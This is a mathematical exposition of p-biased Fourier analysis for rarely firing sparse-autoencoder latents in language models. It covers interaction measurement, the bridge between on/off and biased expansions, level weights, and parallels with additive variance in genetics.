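# P-biased Fourier analysis for features that are rarely active

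## Sparse latents as on/off inputs, and why uniform averaging misdescribes them

P-biased Fourier analysis studies functions of many on/off inputs when each input is on with some probability p, independently of the others. It writes the function as a sum of terms, one for each set of inputs. The terms show how much of the function's behaviour comes from single inputs and how much from pairs, triples and larger groups. The ordinary version fixes p at one half. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (Filmus, 2025) explains that the biased version is useful for random graphs, where each input is a possible edge between two vertices and p, the chance that the edge is present, is often close to zero. Language model researchers now have similar inputs, because they can describe a model's internal state by a long list of learned features, of which well under one percent are usually active at once.

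### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. Individual entries of that vector seldom match anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes the vector using many more directions than the vector has entries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as two maps. The encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function that turns most of the results into zeros. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its own fixed direction and adds up the products. Training adjusts both maps so that this sum approximates the original vector while few of the numbers are non-zero.

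Each learned direction is called a latent, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because "feature" can also mean a hypothetical concept that the model uses, which a learned direction may not match.

A latent fires on a token when its number is above zero. In Gemma Scope, the encoder zeroes any number below that latent's learned threshold, so the count of active latents varies from token to token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers on every token and zeroes the rest.

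One example is latent 29,725 in a Gemma Scope dictionary trained on layer 16 of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Its machine-written label on Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent, is "ratios, rates, or density". When it fires, it pushes the model towards next tokens such as "ratio" and "per". Its firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, is 0.568%, or about 1 in 176.

Add the firing rates of all the latents in a dictionary and the total is L, the average number active on one token. The dictionary literature calls this number L0. Dividing L by the number of latents, n, gives the average firing rate, and in published dictionaries it is always small:

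- The 256 dictionaries that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained on Llama-3.1-8B have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each, with around 50 active. The average rates are about 1 in 650 and 1 in 2,600.
- For Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released widths from 16,000 to a million latents and values of L from 10 to 150. The densest combination has an average rate of about 1 in 110 and the sparsest about 1 in 100,000.
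- Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. They ran many of their comparisons at L = 128, and a dictionary of 16 million with that many active would have an average rate of 1 in 125,000. About 7% of its latents were dead, meaning that they had not fired once in 10 million tokens.

The dictionary that contains latent 29,725 makes a convenient running example, since its numbers are powers of two. It has n = 65,536 latents, of which L = 128 are active on an average token, so p = 128/65,536 = 1/512, or just under 0.2%. (Latent 29,725 therefore fires about three times as often as the average.)

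### Interactions, and the aim of inspecting every latent

Lieberum and colleagues list hoped-for uses of this kind of work, including fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents. Some researchers have the more ambitious aim of going through every latent in a model and concluding that some kind of computation is absent. A complete inventory might establish that, which testing the model on examples cannot do because the behaviour might appear only on an input nobody tried.

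But an inventory of single latents is enough only if their effects add up. Let f be some measured output of the model, say its score for a particular next word, and take two latents i and j with everything else fixed. There are four cases to compare, and the joint effect of the pair is

f(both on) − f(only i on) − f(only j on) + f(neither on).

The joint effect is zero if the separate effects add, and it is called an interaction when it is not zero. Suppose the score is 0 with neither latent on, 1 with only the first on and 2 with only the second on. If the effects added, the score with both on would be 3. If the model gives 9 instead, the joint effect is 6, and studying each latent alone would not have revealed it. For a larger set of latents, the joint effect is the same alternating sum, taken over all the on/off settings of its members. It is zero whenever one member's effect does not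 depend on the others.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". Adding a "star" latent to a "coffee" latent cannot distinguish the company from a passage that happens to mention a star and some coffee. An ordinary dictionary can represent the company with a separate latent, which improves the reconstruction but hides the fact that the concept has parts. *PolySAE* instead adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples of latents. The strength of the learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often the latents occurred together (r = 0.06), so counting which latents fire together is a poor way to find the ones that interact. The ordinary covariance between latents, by contrast, tracked co-occurrence closely (r = 0.82).

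*PolySAE* is about reconstructing the model's activations, but interactions can also arise later, because the layers above the dictionary are nonlinear and can amplify or cancel contributions that the decoder only added together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured these later interactions in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, kept or removed each one at random with probability one half, and recorded how the model's output changed. They then fitted the best additive prediction and measured the share of the variance it missed. The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though many of the values were small, such as about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Adding pair terms improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 main settings and raised the average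 rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

That is moderately good news for the inventory, since most of the behaviour they measured was additive. But the measurements cover only 16 latents at a time, all of them already active, and an auditor has to worry about the whole dictionary. The auditor also needs the interactions to be few enough, and easy enough to find, that a person or a program could go through them. The 65,536 latents in a single layer form about 2.1 billion possible pairs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a narrower dictionary, about 16,000 latents wide, at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents.

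Sparsity seems like it should help here, because most pairs of latents rarely interact. Whether it does is a mathematical question about functions of rarely active inputs, and we first have to simplify the latents to state it precisely.

### What the on/off description leaves out

We simplify by setting y_i = 1 when latent i fires and y_i = 0 when it does not. Each token then becomes a string of 65,536 zeros and ones, and f becomes a function of that string.

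This discards activation strength, which carries information. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries whose latents could only be 0 or 1, and found that reconstruction error went up. They also note that many ordinary latents are interpretable only when they fire strongly. One of their examples fires inside Python documentation strings across the top 70% of its activation range, and in unrelated contexts below that. Counting every firing as a 1 treats the two alike. Training the latents to be binary doesn't solve the problem either. The binary dictionaries developed some latents that fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak activations had moved into these latents.

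Two tokens can have the same latents on at different strengths, and the model may respond to them differently, so the pattern of ones and zeros does not by itself determine the output. Making f well defined therefore requires a convention. One option is to set every active latent to a standard strength. Another is to average the output over all the strengths that go with a pattern. Ma and colleagues instead work on one token at a time, and "on" means that the latent keeps the strength it had on that token. The algebra is the same under all three conventions, but the numerical results can differ.

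The simplest p-biased model also assumes that the latents fire independently and all at the same rate. Neither assumption holds for real latents, since some are correlated and some fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that these dense latents appear to fire often for good reasons. The independent model is still the sensible place to start, because it gets the rarity right and every quantity in it has an exact formula. Correlation and unequal rates can be added once those formulas are clear.

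### The uniform expansion

The standard theory starts from the uniform measure, in which every input is on with probability 1/2, independently. It codes an input that is off as x_i = +1 and an input that is on as x_i = −1, so that x_i = 1 − 2y_i. For any set S of inputs, the parity function χ_S is the product of the x_i with i in S. It equals +1 when an even number of the latents in S fire and −1 when an odd number do. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on the subject, shows that every real-valued function of these inputs is a weighted sum of parity functions in exactly one way:

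f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with one term for each set S.

The weights f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients. Take the function that equals −1 when latents 1 and 2 both fire and +1 otherwise. Its expansion is

f = 1/2 + (1/2)x_1 + (1/2)x_2 − (1/2)x_1x_2,

and the last term is the interaction.

The coefficients are useful because their squares add up to the average of f², a result known as Parseval's theorem. The product of two different parity functions is the parity of the inputs that appear in exactly one of them, since any input that appears in both contributes x_i² = 1. Because the inputs are independent, the average of that parity is the product of the averages of its x_i, and each of those is zero because on and off are equally likely. The cross terms in f² therefore average to zero, leaving only the squared coefficients. The empty set's coefficient is the mean of f, so the other squares add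 up to the variance. In the example, all four squares are 1/4, so the variance is 3/4, and a third of it comes from the interaction.

The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. A function of degree 2 has pairwise interactions but no higher-order ones. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs, and a k-junta depends on k of them (Bun, 2022, *Spectral Concentration and Learning*). A k-junta has degree at most k, but a low-degree function is not necessarily a junta. For example, a sum of 65,536 separate effects, one for each latent in the dictionary, has degree 1 but depends on every latent. Either property would help an auditor, because low degree limits how many latents can interact at once and being a junta limits how many matter at all.

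### Where the averages go wrong

Nothing in the expansion is false for rarely active inputs. The formula for f holds at every one of the 2^65,536 possible strings, including those that real tokens produce. The trouble is with the averages, which give almost all their weight to strings that no text produces. For the running example:

| | Uniform measure | p = 1/512 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of latents on | 32,768 | 128 |
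| Standard deviation of that number | 128 | 11.3 |
| Chance that a given pair fires together | 1/4 | 1/262,144 |
| Average of x_i | 0 | 255/256 |
| Variance of the "both fire" function above | 3/4 | about 1/65,536 |

A token with 128 active latents lies 255 standard deviations below the mean under the uniform measure, and a token with 256 still lies 254 below. The total uniform probability of all strings with 128 or fewer latents on is less than 2^−64,000.

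Neuronpedia's page for latent 29,725 uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. Two latents that fire independently at the average rate would both fire on about 12 of those tokens. Under the uniform measure, the expected number is 786,432.

The fourth row of the table shows why the theory fails. The proof of Parseval's theorem requires the average of x_i to be zero, but at p = 1/512 it is nearly 1. Different parity functions, which should be uncorrelated, become almost identical. For the parities of two single latents, the average of their product is (255/256)², or about 0.992, where the uniform measure gives 0. The squared coefficients therefore no longer sum to the variance. In the "both fire" example, they still sum to 3/4 once the mean is excluded, but on real tokens the function is +1 all but once in 262,144 times, so its variance is about 49,000 times smaller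 than 3/4.

The uniform coefficients also average over the wrong inputs. A formula that Ma and colleagues prove gives the uniform coefficient of a pair as one quarter of its joint effect, averaged over all settings of the other latents. This average suits their experiment, which keeps or removes 16 active latents by coin flips. Over the whole dictionary, however, it covers backgrounds in which about 32,767 other latents are firing. Two latents could interact strongly on every token where both are active and still have a uniform coefficient near zero, if their joint effect averages out to almost nothing over those backgrounds. They could also have a large coefficient without ever interacting in text.

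## The p-biased Fourier expansion and its link to on/off polynomials

Parseval's theorem failed at p = 1/512 because its proof requires the average of x_i to be 0, but it was close to 1. The p-biased expansion fixes this by shifting and rescaling each input so that its average is 0 at whatever rate the latents fire. O'Donnell traces the method in theoretical computer science to Furst, Jackson and Smith, who used it in 1991 to extend an algorithm for learning shallow circuits. Talagrand developed it soon afterwards to study thresholds, where a small rise in p takes a property from very unlikely to very likely.

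### Centring and scaling one input

Take a single latent that fires with probability p, and let q = 1 − p. The average of y is p. Since y is 0 or 1, y² = y, so the average of y² is also p and the variance is p − p² = pq. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

φ(y) = (y − p)/√(pq),

which has mean 0 and variance 1. It equals −√(p/q) when the latent is off and √(q/p) when it is on.

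At p = 1/2 these values are −1 and +1, so φ is x with its sign flipped. At p = 1/512 they are −0.044 and 22.6, so φ is slightly below zero on almost every token and large on the rare tokens where the latent fires. Those tokens contribute 511/512 of its variance.

Higher powers of φ are even more lopsided. Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2021) give a formula for the average of φ⁴ in *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* that simplifies to 1/(pq) − 3. This average is 1 at p = 1/2 and 510 at p = 1/512. At p = 1/512, a sample of 300 tokens has a 56% chance of containing no firings, and the average estimated from such a sample would be about 0.000004.

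O'Donnell's book codes "true" (here, a latent that fires) as −1 and "false" as +1, so its basis function for one input is −φ. Its coefficient for a set S is (−1)^|S| times the one used here, which flips the sign for single latents and triples but not for pairs. The squared coefficients are the same, so the variances don't change. The book also defines σ as 2√(pq), which is twice the standard deviation of y.

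### Products over sets

For a set S of latents, let φ_S be the product of φ(y_i) over the members of S, with φ_S = 1 for the empty set. At p = 1/512, φ_S for a pair of latents equals 511 when both fire, −1 when exactly one does, and 1/511 when neither does.

These functions are orthonormal, meaning the average of φ_S φ_T is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise. Because the latents fire independently, this average is a product of one factor per latent. A latent in both sets contributes the average of φ², which is 1. If S and T differ, at least one latent is in only one of them. It contributes the average of φ, which is 0, so the whole product is 0.

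There are 2^n of these functions, one per set, and the space of functions on n on/off inputs has dimension 2^n. Orthonormal functions are linearly independent, so they form a basis, and every f has exactly one expansion

f(y) = Σ f̂_p(S) φ_S(y).

Multiplying both sides by φ_S and averaging removes every term except the one for S, so f̂_p(S) is the average of f·φ_S. Parseval's theorem follows as before, so the squared coefficients of the non-empty sets add up to the variance.

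For the "both fire" function from the previous section, the squared uniform coefficients gave 3/4, but the variance was about 1/65,536. At p = 1/512, the function's p-biased coefficients are about −0.00017 for each latent and −0.0039 for the pair. Their squares sum to the variance of about 1/65,536, and the pair's coefficient accounts for 99.6% of it.

One convenience of the uniform theory is lost. O'Donnell cautions that the product of two p-biased basis functions, unlike that of two parity functions, is generally not another basis function. The reason is visible in a single latent:

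φ² = 1 + ((q − p)/√(pq)) φ.

The second term vanishes at p = 1/2. At p = 1/512 its multiplier is 22.6, so multiplying φ_{1,2} by φ_{1} gives φ_{2} + 22.6 φ_{1,2}, whereas the uniform rule gives only φ_{2}. Proofs that rely on multiplying characters therefore don't carry over automatically, but results that need only orthonormality do.

### The on/off expansion

The basis functions depend on p, so the coefficients do too, even though f itself stays the same. Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, avoid this by writing f as a polynomial in the 0/1 variables:

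f(y) = Σ c(S) Π_{i∈S} y_i.

They call it the y-expansion and say it is better suited to small p. The product for S equals 1 when every latent in S fires and 0 otherwise, so f(y) is the sum of c(S) over all sets S whose latents are all on. The coefficient c(S) is the joint effect of the latents in S when all other latents are off.

The on/off expansion is often much shorter than a Fourier expansion. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that a function that checks whether d particular inputs are all on needs 2^d non-zero Fourier coefficients (1,024 for d = 10). The same function is a single term in the on/off expansion.

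The drawback is that the products are not orthogonal. Whenever y_1y_2 is 1, y_1 is also 1, so the two are correlated. Their correlation is √(p/(1 + p)), which is 0.58 at p = 1/2 and only 0.044 at p = 1/512. Rare firing therefore makes any two such terms nearly uncorrelated. But y_1 is correlated with 65,535 pair terms in the running example, and many small correlations can add up. The sum of the squared c(S) is not the variance.

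### The bridge between the two

So one expansion has coefficients that stay fixed, and the other has coefficients that account for variance. A short formula connects them. Let J_p(S) be the average joint effect of S, taken over the ways the other latents can fire at rate p. Then

f̂_p(S) = (pq)^(|S|/2) J_p(S), where J_p(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} p^(|T|−|S|) c(T).

We can derive the sum for J_p(S) by finding what the product for a single set T in the on/off expansion contributes. If S has a member outside T, switching that member on or off leaves the product unchanged, so the alternating sum cancels to zero. If S lies inside T, the product is zero unless all of S is on, so only the term with all of S on survives. That term is the product of the y_i over the latents in T but not in S. There are |T| − |S| such latents, each on independently with probability p, so the term's average is p^(|T|−|S|). Multiplying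 this average by c(T) and adding over all T that contain S gives the sum.

For the other half, we rearrange the definition of φ as y_i = p + √(pq) φ(y_i) and substitute this into the product for T. Expanding the product gives one term for each subset S of T. Each member of S contributes √(pq) φ(y_i) and each other member of T contributes p, so the coefficient of φ_S is (pq)^(|S|/2) p^(|T|−|S|). Multiplying this by c(T) and summing over all T containing S gives (pq)^(|S|/2) J_p(S). Since f has only one p-biased expansion, this sum is f̂_p(S).

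*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves the same relation in cooperative game theory. The inputs are players who each join a coalition with some probability, f is the coalition's worth, and J_p(S) measures how strongly the players in S interact. At p = 1/2, a pair's coefficient is a quarter of its average joint effect, which is the result Ma and colleagues used for their coin-flip experiments.

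Marichal and Mathonet also rewrite the expansion without the scaling:

f(y) = Σ J_p(S) Π_{i∈S} (y_i − p).

The p-biased expansion is the Taylor series of the polynomial f around the point where every y_i equals p. The on/off expansion is the Taylor series of f around the point where every y_i equals 0, and the uniform expansion is centred where every y_i equals 1/2. Changing p therefore moves the centre of the series without changing the polynomial.

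The choice of centre can decide whether an interaction shows up at all. One of Marichal and Mathonet's examples is a majority vote among three players,

f = y_1y_2 + y_2y_3 + y_1y_3 − 2y_1y_2y_3.

The average joint effect of players 1 and 2 is 1 − 2p. If player 3 is absent, players 1 and 2 must both be present to win, and their joint effect is +1. If player 3 is present, either of them is enough, and their joint effect is −1. At p = 1/2 the two effects cancel, so the pair appears not to interact. At p = 1/512 the average is 0.996.

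An experimenter who had measured everything at p = 1/2 could still recover that number, because Marichal and Mathonet give a formula for moving between rates:

J_r(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} (r − p)^(|T|−|S|) J_p(T).

Here the triple has a joint effect of −2 and the factor r − p is 1/512 − 1/2 = −0.498, so the pair's value at 1/512 is 0 + (−0.498)(−2) = 0.996. This calculation requires the triple's effect, so someone who had measured only single players and pairs at p = 1/2 could not know that the pair interacts when players are rarely present.

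### A worked example

Let f = 3y_1 + y_2 + 4y_1y_2. The output is 0 when neither latent is on, 3 when only the first is on, 1 when only the second is on, and 8 when both are on. The on/off coefficients are c({1}) = 3, c({2}) = 1 and c({1,2}) = 4, and they don't depend on the firing rate.

Replacing each y_i with p + √(pq) φ(y_i) and collecting terms gives

f = (4p + 4p²) + (3 + 4p)√(pq) φ_{1} + (1 + 4p)√(pq) φ_{2} + 4pq φ_{1,2}.

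The average effect of latent 1 is 3 + 4p, because switching it on adds 3 when latent 2 is off and 7 when latent 2 is on. The pair's joint effect is always 4, since there are no other latents for it to depend on.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one input, √(pq) | 0.5 | 0.0995 |
| Mean of f | 3 | 0.0404 |
| Coefficient of latent 1 | 2.5 | 0.3025 |
| Coefficient of latent 2 | 1.5 | 0.1035 |
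| Coefficient of the pair | 1 | 0.0396 |
| Squared coefficients, in the same order | 6.25, 2.25, 1 | 0.09149, 0.01071, 0.00157 |
| Variance (sum of the squares) | 9.5 | 0.10377 |
| Pair's share of the variance | 10.5% | 1.5% |

We can check the variance at p = 1/2 directly. The four outputs 0, 3, 1 and 8 are equally likely. Their mean is 3 and the mean of their squares is 18.5, so the variance is 18.5 − 3² = 9.5.

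The pair's share falls by a factor of seven, although c({1,2}) is 4 in both columns. Each latent in a set contributes a factor of pq to the squared coefficient, so a pair's squared coefficient shrinks roughly as p² while a single latent's shrinks as p. In this example the pair's share is about 1.6p once p is small, and at p = 1/512 it is 0.31%. (The drop happens because both latents also have effects of their own. The "both fire" function has no such terms, and there the pair's share rose.)

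Even when the share is small, an additive description can be far off on some patterns. Marichal and Mathonet show that the additive prediction with the least average squared error keeps the mean and the single-latent terms and drops the rest. At p = 1/2 that prediction is −1 + 5y_1 + 3y_2, which is off by exactly 1 on all four patterns. At p = 0.01 it is −0.0004 + 3.04y_1 + 1.04y_2. This is within 0.04 of the true output on three patterns, but when both latents fire it gives 4.08 and the true output is 8.

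The additive prediction fits that pattern poorly, but the pattern occurs on only one token in 10,000. This is a sensible tradeoff for predicting the output on typical text. An auditor looking for rare dangerous behaviour would be worried about exactly those tokens, so for that purpose the 4 matters more than the 1.5%.

### Small p with many latents

As p goes to 0 with n fixed, J_p(S) tends to c(S). Each set T that strictly contains S has its coefficient multiplied by at least one factor of p, and the number of such sets is fixed, so their combined contribution goes to 0. When p is small, the latents outside S are almost certainly all off, and c(S) is the joint effect of the latents in S in that case.

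A sparse dictionary has a small p but is not close to this limit, because n is large enough that 128 latents are on. For a single latent in the running example, the sum for J_p contains 65,535 sets with one extra member. Each has weight 1/512, so their weights total about 128. The sets with two extra members have weights totaling about 8,200.

Suppose c({1}) = 1 and c({1, j}) = −0.01 for every other latent j, with no higher-order terms. At p = 1/512, about 128 of the 65,535 other latents are active on average, so the average effect of latent 1 is 1 − 0.01 × 128 = −0.28. Latent 1 therefore raises the output by 1 when it is active alone, but lowers the output on average. An auditor who checked the 65,535 interactions one at a time might dismiss each as negligible and would then get the sign of the average effect wrong.

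Like the uniform coefficients, the on/off coefficients therefore describe effects against backgrounds that are unusual in text. The uniform coefficients describe backgrounds with about 32,768 latents on, and c(S) describes a background with none. If f has only a few non-zero terms, it is still natural to list the c(S), because they determine the value of f on every input. J_p(S) describes what a latent or a pair usually does in text.

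### Separate firing rates

Nothing in the derivation requires all latents to fire at the same rate. If latent i fires with probability p_i, use φ_i(y_i) = (y_i − p_i)/√(p_i q_i), with q_i = 1 − p_i. Marichal and Mathonet work in this generality from the start, and the bridge becomes

f̂(S) = Π_{i∈S} √(p_i q_i) × J(S), where J(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} c(T) Π_{i∈T, i∉S} p_i.

The scaling depends on the firing rates of the latents in S, and the average joint effect depends on the firing rates of the latents outside S. For the same average joint effect, a pair made up of the frequently firing latent 29,725 and an average latent has a coefficient 1.7 times as large as a pair of average latents, and contributes 2.9 times as much variance.

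Dense latents matter more. In the worked example, if latent 2 fires on half of all tokens while latent 1 stays at a rate of 0.01, the average effect of latent 1 rises from 3.04 to 5, and the pair's share of the variance rises from 1.5% to 7.1%.

### From on/off to activation strength

The on/off description treats a weak firing and a strong one alike. A more general decomposition keeps the strengths, provided that the latents are still independent. Let z_i be the activation strength of latent i, with z_i = 0 when it is off, and let f depend on all the z_i. The decomposition starts from averages of f in which some strengths are known:

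- f_∅ is the overall average of f.
- f_{1} is the average of f given z_1, minus f_∅.
- f_{1,2} is the average of f given z_1 and z_2, minus f_{1}, f_{2} and f_∅.

Similarly, the piece for a larger set S is what knowing the strengths in S adds to the prediction beyond what all the smaller subsets of S already supplied. O'Donnell calls this the orthogonal decomposition and lists its other names, including Hoeffding, Efron–Stein and ANOVA (analysis of variance). Hoeffding introduced the idea in 1948 for functions that treat all their inputs alike, and Efron and Stein described the general version in the late 1970s.

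Hatami's lecture notes, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, show that two properties determine the pieces completely: f_S depends only on the inputs in S, and averaging it over any one of those inputs gives zero. These properties make different pieces orthogonal. If S and T differ, some input is in one set but not the other. Averaging f_S f_T over that input gives zero, because one factor doesn't depend on it and the other averages to zero. The average of f² is therefore the sum of the averages of f_S², as in Parseval's theorem.

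For on/off inputs, f_S is exactly f̂_p(S) φ_S. An on/off input has only two values, so any function of it with mean zero is a multiple of φ, and one coefficient per set is enough to specify f_S. An activation strength can take many values, so f_{1} can be any curve with mean zero. For example, a latent might have no effect below some strength and a large effect above it, and a single coefficient would not be enough to specify that curve.

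In the simplest case, f = z_1, suppose that the latent fires at rate p = 1/512, with strengths of mean a and standard deviation a/2. If every firing had the average strength, the variance would be pq·a². The variation in strength among firings adds p·a²/4, which is about a fifth of the total. An on/off description ignores strength, so it would leave out this fifth. It would not count it as an interaction, because only one latent is involved.

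Products of strengths, such as the pair terms that Koromilas and colleagues add to the decoder, also split up neatly. If m_1 and m_2 are the average strengths over all tokens, including those where the latents are off, then

z_1z_2 = m_1m_2 + m_2(z_1 − m_1) + m_1(z_2 − m_2) + (z_1 − m_1)(z_2 − m_2).

Only the last term counts as an interaction, although the formula we started from had nothing except a product in it.

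The bridge formula must change slightly when a latent can be on at many strengths, because "on minus off" is then no longer a single number. Keevash and colleagues note that this difference has no good analogue for general inputs, and they use f minus its average over z_i instead. For an on/off latent, that quantity is (y_i − p) times the old difference, so it carries the same information. Applying this operation once for each latent in S and then averaging over all the latents outside S gives f_S. The pieces are therefore still average joint effects, but they are measured relative to each latent's average behaviour instead of its off state.

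All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) contrasts this case, which has an explicit formula, with the general case of dependent inputs, where no closed form exists and computing the terms of the decomposition means solving an intractable optimisation problem.

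## How degree and influence change as latents fire less often

The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. Although the p-biased coefficients depend on p, the degree is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

To see why, let d be the size of the largest set with a non-zero on/off coefficient c(S). The bridge formula builds the p-biased coefficient of a set S out of the c(T) for sets T that contain S. If S has more than d members, all of those c(T) are zero. If S has exactly d members, only c(S) itself can be non-zero, so

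f̂_p(S) = (pq)^(d/2) c(S).

The multiplier is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the largest sets keep their non-zero coefficients at every firing rate. (At p = 0 or p = 1 only one string ever occurs, and every function is constant on it.)

O'Donnell defines degree as the smallest k for which f is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k inputs, so degree does not depend on p. The coefficients of sets with fewer than k inputs can still be zero at one value of p and non-zero at another. In the three-player majority vote, for example, the coefficient of a pair is zero at p = 1/2 and non-zero at every other p.

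The level-k weight, W_k, is the sum of the squared p-biased coefficients over all sets of size k. By Parseval's theorem, the weights from level 1 upwards add up to the variance, so W_k divided by the variance is the share due to k-way interactions. This share can change greatly with p while the degree stays the same.

### AND, OR and XOR

Three functions of two latents show how differently the shares can behave. AND is 1 when both latents fire, OR is 1 when at least one fires, and XOR is 1 when exactly one fires. Otherwise each is 0. Their on/off expansions are

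- AND = y_1y_2
- OR = y_1 + y_2 − y_1y_2
- XOR = y_1 + y_2 − 2y_1y_2.

With only two latents, the pair's average joint effect equals its on/off coefficient, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. The level-2 weight is p²q² times the square of that coefficient, so it is p²q² for AND and OR and 4p²q² for XOR.

A function with values 0 and 1 that equals 1 with probability m has variance m(1 − m). For AND, m = p² and the variance is p²(1 − p)(1 + p). For OR, m = 1 − q² = p(2 − p) and the variance is p(2 − p)q². For XOR, m = 2pq and the variance is 2pq(1 − 2pq), where 1 − 2pq can also be written as (1 − 2p)² + 2pq. Dividing the level-2 weights by these variances gives the pair's share:

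| | Joint effect | Level-2 share of variance | At p = 1/2 | At p = 1/512 | Variance at p = 1/512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (1 − p)/(1 + p) | 1/3 | 99.6% | 0.0000038 |
| OR | −1 | p/(2 − p) | 1/3 | 0.1% | 0.0039 |
| XOR | −2 | 2pq/((1 − 2p)² + 2pq) | 1 | 0.4% | 0.0039 |

At p = 1/2, XOR is a pure interaction, since knowing whether one latent fires doesn't help predict the output. At p = 1/512, XOR is almost perfectly additive. The sum y_1 + y_2 equals XOR except on tokens where both latents fire, which is one token in 262,144 if they are independent. The sum approximates OR even more closely, because it is off by 1 instead of 2 on those tokens.

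AND has no such approximation. Its output is 1 only on the rare tokens where both latents fire, and the best additive prediction on those tokens is about 0.004.

AND and OR have the same level-2 weight at every p. Their pair shares differ at p = 1/512 because OR's single-latent effects account for about a thousand times as much variance as its joint effect. XOR has the largest joint effect of the three, but its pair share is still tiny. A small pair share therefore means that the single-latent effects are large relative to the joint effect, which can be any size.

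The pattern reverses for latents that fire on most tokens. For two latents that each fire on 90% of tokens, the pair's share is 5% for AND and 82% for OR.

### The same effect in genetics

Geneticists have met a similar problem. Biological pathways suggest that genes interact heavily, yet most of the genetic variation in traits such as height or milk yield looks additive. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) argued that the frequencies of the gene variants explain much of this discrepancy.

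Hill and colleagues drew part of their evidence from Australian twin studies covering 86 traits. If genetic effects are additive and shared environment plays no part, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between non-identical twins. The average correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins. Shared environment and interactions shift that ratio in opposite directions, so their effects could cancel, but Hill and colleagues thought an exact cancellation unlikely.

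They then calculated how much of the variance would be additive under different kinds of gene action. One of their models resembles XOR, except that each individual carries two copies of each gene. In that model, the additive share is zero when both variants have frequency 0.5, 43% at frequency 0.3 and 88% at frequency 0.1, even though the rule that turns genes into traits stays the same.

*The long-term effects of genomic selection* reports a similar gap in a simulation. Interactions between genes generated almost 50% of the variation in total genetic value, but the variance component for interactions was only 5%. The rest of their effect appeared as additive variance. For a language model, a good additive fit on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that the latents do not interact.

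One row of the table in Hill and colleagues shows the opposite pattern. Their "duplicate factor" model resembles OR, because the trait changes when any one of the relevant variants is present. With two genes and mostly extreme frequencies, about three quarters of the variance is additive. With 100 genes, the additive share rounds to zero under every frequency distribution they tried. Those distributions include both common and rare variants, so an average individual carries about 100 of the 200 possible copies. The two-latent examples don't show this effect because they almost never have several relevant inputs on at once, whereas a sparse dictionary has 128 latents on at once.

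### Two ways for p to become small

The effect of small p depends on how the number of latents, n, changes as p shrinks. If n stays fixed as p goes to 0, then J_p(S), the average joint effect of S, approaches c(S), and the squared coefficient of a set S of size k is about p^k c(S)².

Let m be the size of the smallest non-empty set with a non-zero c(S). Level m has weight of order p^m, and each larger set contributes at most order p^(m+1). Sets smaller than m can also have non-zero p-biased coefficients, because these coefficients include the average effect of the larger sets that contain them. For a set of size k below m, that average effect is at most of order p^(m−k), so the squared coefficient is at most of order p^k × p^(2m−2k) = p^(2m−k), which is also much smaller than p^m.

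All of the variance therefore moves to level m. This level is 1 for OR and XOR, 2 for a two-way AND, and 3 for a function that requires three latents together. At p = 1/512, the three-way AND has 99.4% of its variance at level 3. So rare firing pushes variance towards single latents only if some latent has an effect when it fires alone.

Now suppose that n grows as p shrinks, with L = np fixed. The number of sets of size k is about n^k/k!, and each contributes about p^k J_p(S)². Multiplying these gives

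W_k ≈ (L^k/k!) × (the average of J_p(S)² over all sets of size k).

Each set still matters less as p falls, but the number of sets grows just fast enough to compensate. At L = 128, the factor L^k/k! is 128 for single latents, about 8,200 for pairs and about 350,000 for triples, and it keeps growing until k reaches about 128. Sparsity alone therefore does not suppress high orders, which are small only if the joint effects are small or most sets have none.

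Suppose every latent has an average effect of size 1 and interacts with D others, with joint effects of size 1. There are then nD/2 interacting pairs, so the ratio of level-2 to level-1 weight is Dpq/2, or about D/1,026. If each latent interacts with ten others, pairs have about 1% as much weight as single latents. The two weights are equal when each latent interacts with about 1,000 others, which is still under 2% of the dictionary.

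The output's variance also limits how strong such widespread interactions can be. An output that always lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability, has variance at most 1/4. Spreading all of that variance evenly over the 2.1 billion pairs in the running example would give each pair an average joint effect of about 0.0055. Larger interactions are possible only if fewer pairs have them.

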